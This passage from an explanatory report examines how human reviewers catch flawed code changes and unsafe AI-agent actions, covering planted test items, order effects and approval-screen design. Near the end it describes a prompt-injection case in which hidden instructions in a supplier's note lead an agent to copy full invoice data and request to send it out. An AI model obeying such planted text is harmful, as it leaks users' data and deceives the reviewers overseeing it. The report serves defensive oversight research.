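Airports regularly insert *test items*, items of known quality, into security screeners' work. Software adds an X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real bag and records whether the screener notices it. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that this system makes threat images less rare, gives screeners feedback and identifies those who need more training. At many airports, screeners who miss too many test images must retrain and pass a test before they return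 to work.

At the airport in the study, screeners caught 88% of the test images. But when 51 screeners rated a sample of 600 images, they judged about a third unrealistic. In some, the inserted weapon seemed to pass through another object. Others showed a threat where no attacker would hide it, such as a gun lying on a small purse. A high score on such images may show that people can recognise a test rather than a real threat.

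Similarly, companies that pay online workers to label data include questions with known answers to check whether the workers are paying attention. Qarout and colleagues suggest that these questions could also balance a batch with too many items of one kind. This would suit a queue that has already been filtered. If one of five remaining changes is flawed, adding a test item with a subtle flaw raises the share of flawed changes from 20% to 33%.

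Becker and colleagues found that test items can help people detect rare targets. In one experiment, 81 students searched for a T or an O among similar shapes, and each letter appeared in 10% of the ordinary trials. The researchers then added 50 trials that always contained one of the two letters, usually the same one. Detection of that letter in the ordinary trials rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the other letter rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be due to chance. In another experiment, detection did not improve for a letter that never appeared in the added trials.

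In eye tracking, people tended to look first at shapes that resembled the letter they had seen most often in the added trials, which may explain the result. Test items with missing safety checks might therefore help developers find other missing checks, but do little to help them notice a function that uses the wrong currency. The study used simple letters, so it is unclear how closely a test item in code must resemble the real flaw to help.

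An obviously broken test item would be a poor choice for most purposes. It would remind reviewers to look for broken code, which they already find easily, and it could make the next flawed item look better by contrast. The contrast would do little harm, though. If a team added 100 such items a month and a fifth of them came before a flawed item, a 5-percentage-point rise in false approvals of those flawed items would mean one extra false approval a month. The bigger problem is that a reviewer could catch every obvious test item and still miss most subtle flaws.

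Obvious test items have one use, which is to check whether people are reading at all. Anthropic used a dangerous command this way, and most testers failed the check. Subtly flawed items are better for measuring skill, and they avoid the large gap in quality that should produce the most contrast. They may still trigger the gambler's fallacy, because a reviewer who catches one has just rejected a proposal.

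The team could make a test item by removing one safety check from a sound change. If a reviewer approves it, the tool must block the change and should immediately show the reviewer what they missed. The team also needs to include sound changes in the test, because otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything gets a perfect score.

Individual reviewers' scores are imprecise. A reviewer who catches 12 of 20 flawed test items has a catch rate of 60%, with a margin of error of about 21 percentage points either way. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using missed test items to trigger a break, a change of task or more training. They also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers may reuse the results to evaluate staff. Reviewers who fear this may concentrate on spotting the test items.

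### Can a team fix verdicts afterwards?

A second reviewer could recheck approvals that followed a rejection, but most of the mistakes they find would have nothing to do with the order. If reviewers approve 45% of flawed items and 94% of sound ones after an obvious failure, about 11% of those approvals are mistakes, compared with about 10% of other approvals if 40% of flawed items get through there.

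Rechecking every approval that followed an obvious failure would also mean reading more than 1,200 items a month. A team with less time should start with changes that could do serious harm and approvals that the first reviewer marked as uncertain. It should also recheck very quick approvals of long changes, since Mitchell and colleagues treat review time that does not increase with complexity as a possible sign of fading attention. The second reviewer should see the change outside its original queue and without the first verdict, so that neither influences the second verdict. The first reviewer may become less careful if they know someone else will check.

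Statistical correction avoids the extra reading, but it works better for scores than for verdicts. Wang and Pananjady's method assumes that people follow the scoring rule described earlier, r/(t + 1) for an item that ranks r from the bottom among the first t. It reverses this formula to recover the item's rank, then inserts the item at that place in a sorted list.

Suppose a developer scores four changes in this way. The changes rank A, D, B, C from worst to best, but the developer sees them in alphabetical order.

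| Change | Score | Calculation | Rank so far, from the bottom | List after inserting it, worst first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 × 2 | 1 | A |
| B | 0.67 | 0.67 × 3 | 2 | A, B |
| C | 0.75 | 0.75 × 4 | 3 | A, B, C |
| D | 0.40 | 0.40 × 5 | 2 | A, D, B, C |

The raw scores put D below A because D came after two better changes, but the method puts them in the right order. People made this kind of mistake in an experiment where 50 online workers saw five circles, the smallest first and the second smallest last, and judged how large each was compared with the rest. Afterwards, 25 of them correctly remembered that the last circle was larger than the first, but 16 of those 25 had given it a lower score than the first.

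The correction can also make scores less accurate. When different workers saw the five circles in every possible order, the raw scores were usually close to correct and the method overcorrected them. The method can account for a reviewer's earlier experience by treating it as a number of items already seen, but someone has to estimate that number. Wang and Pananjady recommend the method as an additional tool, for example to identify job candidates whose scores deserve another look.

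Yes-or-no verdicts contain too little information for this method. You can't tell from an approval whether a change ranked first or fourth, and even from a perfect ranking you couldn't tell whether the best change was safe. Li and Ding's equation can handle verdicts, but it separates quality from order by using many verdicts on the same items in different orders, and in an ordinary queue each change gets only one. In the monthly example, reviewers approve 135 of the 300 flawed items that follow a failure. A model might estimate that the order caused 15 of those approvals but could not identify which ones.

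### One item at a time or several together?

Reviewing one item at a time avoids most decoy effects, but contrast with the previous item can still affect the reviewer's judgment, and missing features are harder to notice. When an agent has written several versions of the same change, a tool can show them side by side so that the developer can see the differences. The developer can then accept or reject their preferred version as a separate step, with "none of these" as an option. The extra reading is worthwhile only if the versions differ in ways that matter.

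Actions within one task are a different case, because a flaw may be visible only when a reviewer considers them together. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting an agent finish a logical unit of work before showing all of it to a reviewer. This helps when the agent can undo its work, but not when one of the actions sends an email or spends money.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file. The agent then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The request looks harmless because the user has approved the auditor and the file has an ordinary name.

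The study tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, 20 per screen. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about actions that broke the user's rules. The last two screens contained the same facts, but one listed events in time order and the other organised them by consequence, with a sentence explaining what the action would do, given the earlier steps. In the invoice example, that sentence stated that the file contained full invoice data and would go to the auditor. The table gives the results, with d′ calculated from the approval rates.

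| Screen | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | d′ | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.3 | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 1.4 | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's rules and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 1.6 | 39 seconds |
| Same facts, organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 1.8 | 33 seconds |

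People approved fewer safe actions as the screens became more informative, so they were probably more cautious, but they also became better at telling safe actions from unsafe ones. Most of that improvement came from adding information, and the benefit of organising it by consequence is less certain. After adjustment for differences such as the type of task, the approval rate for unsafe actions was 7.9 points lower when the information was organised by consequence than with the log, but the plausible range runs from 20 points lower to 4 points higher.

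If the same rates applied to the 1,000 flawed items a month, replacing the short description with the log would prevent 225 false approvals, and organising the facts by consequence would prevent another 83. Together, the two changes would add 17 seconds per item, or about 24 hours a month. That is roughly as long as the one-minute pauses, which might prevent 15 false approvals. Reviewers would also reject about 230 more of the 4,000 sound items. These figures are rough because the volunteers judged an agent's actions rather than code, and half of those actions were unsafe.

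The summary of consequences did not help with every flaw. When a violation depended on a connection across several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions with either of the last two screens. The researchers had also made sure that the summaries the volunteers saw were correct. In a separate test, the software that would produce such summaries detected 89% of violations, so a reviewer who relies on it could miss the rest, however well the team orders the queue.
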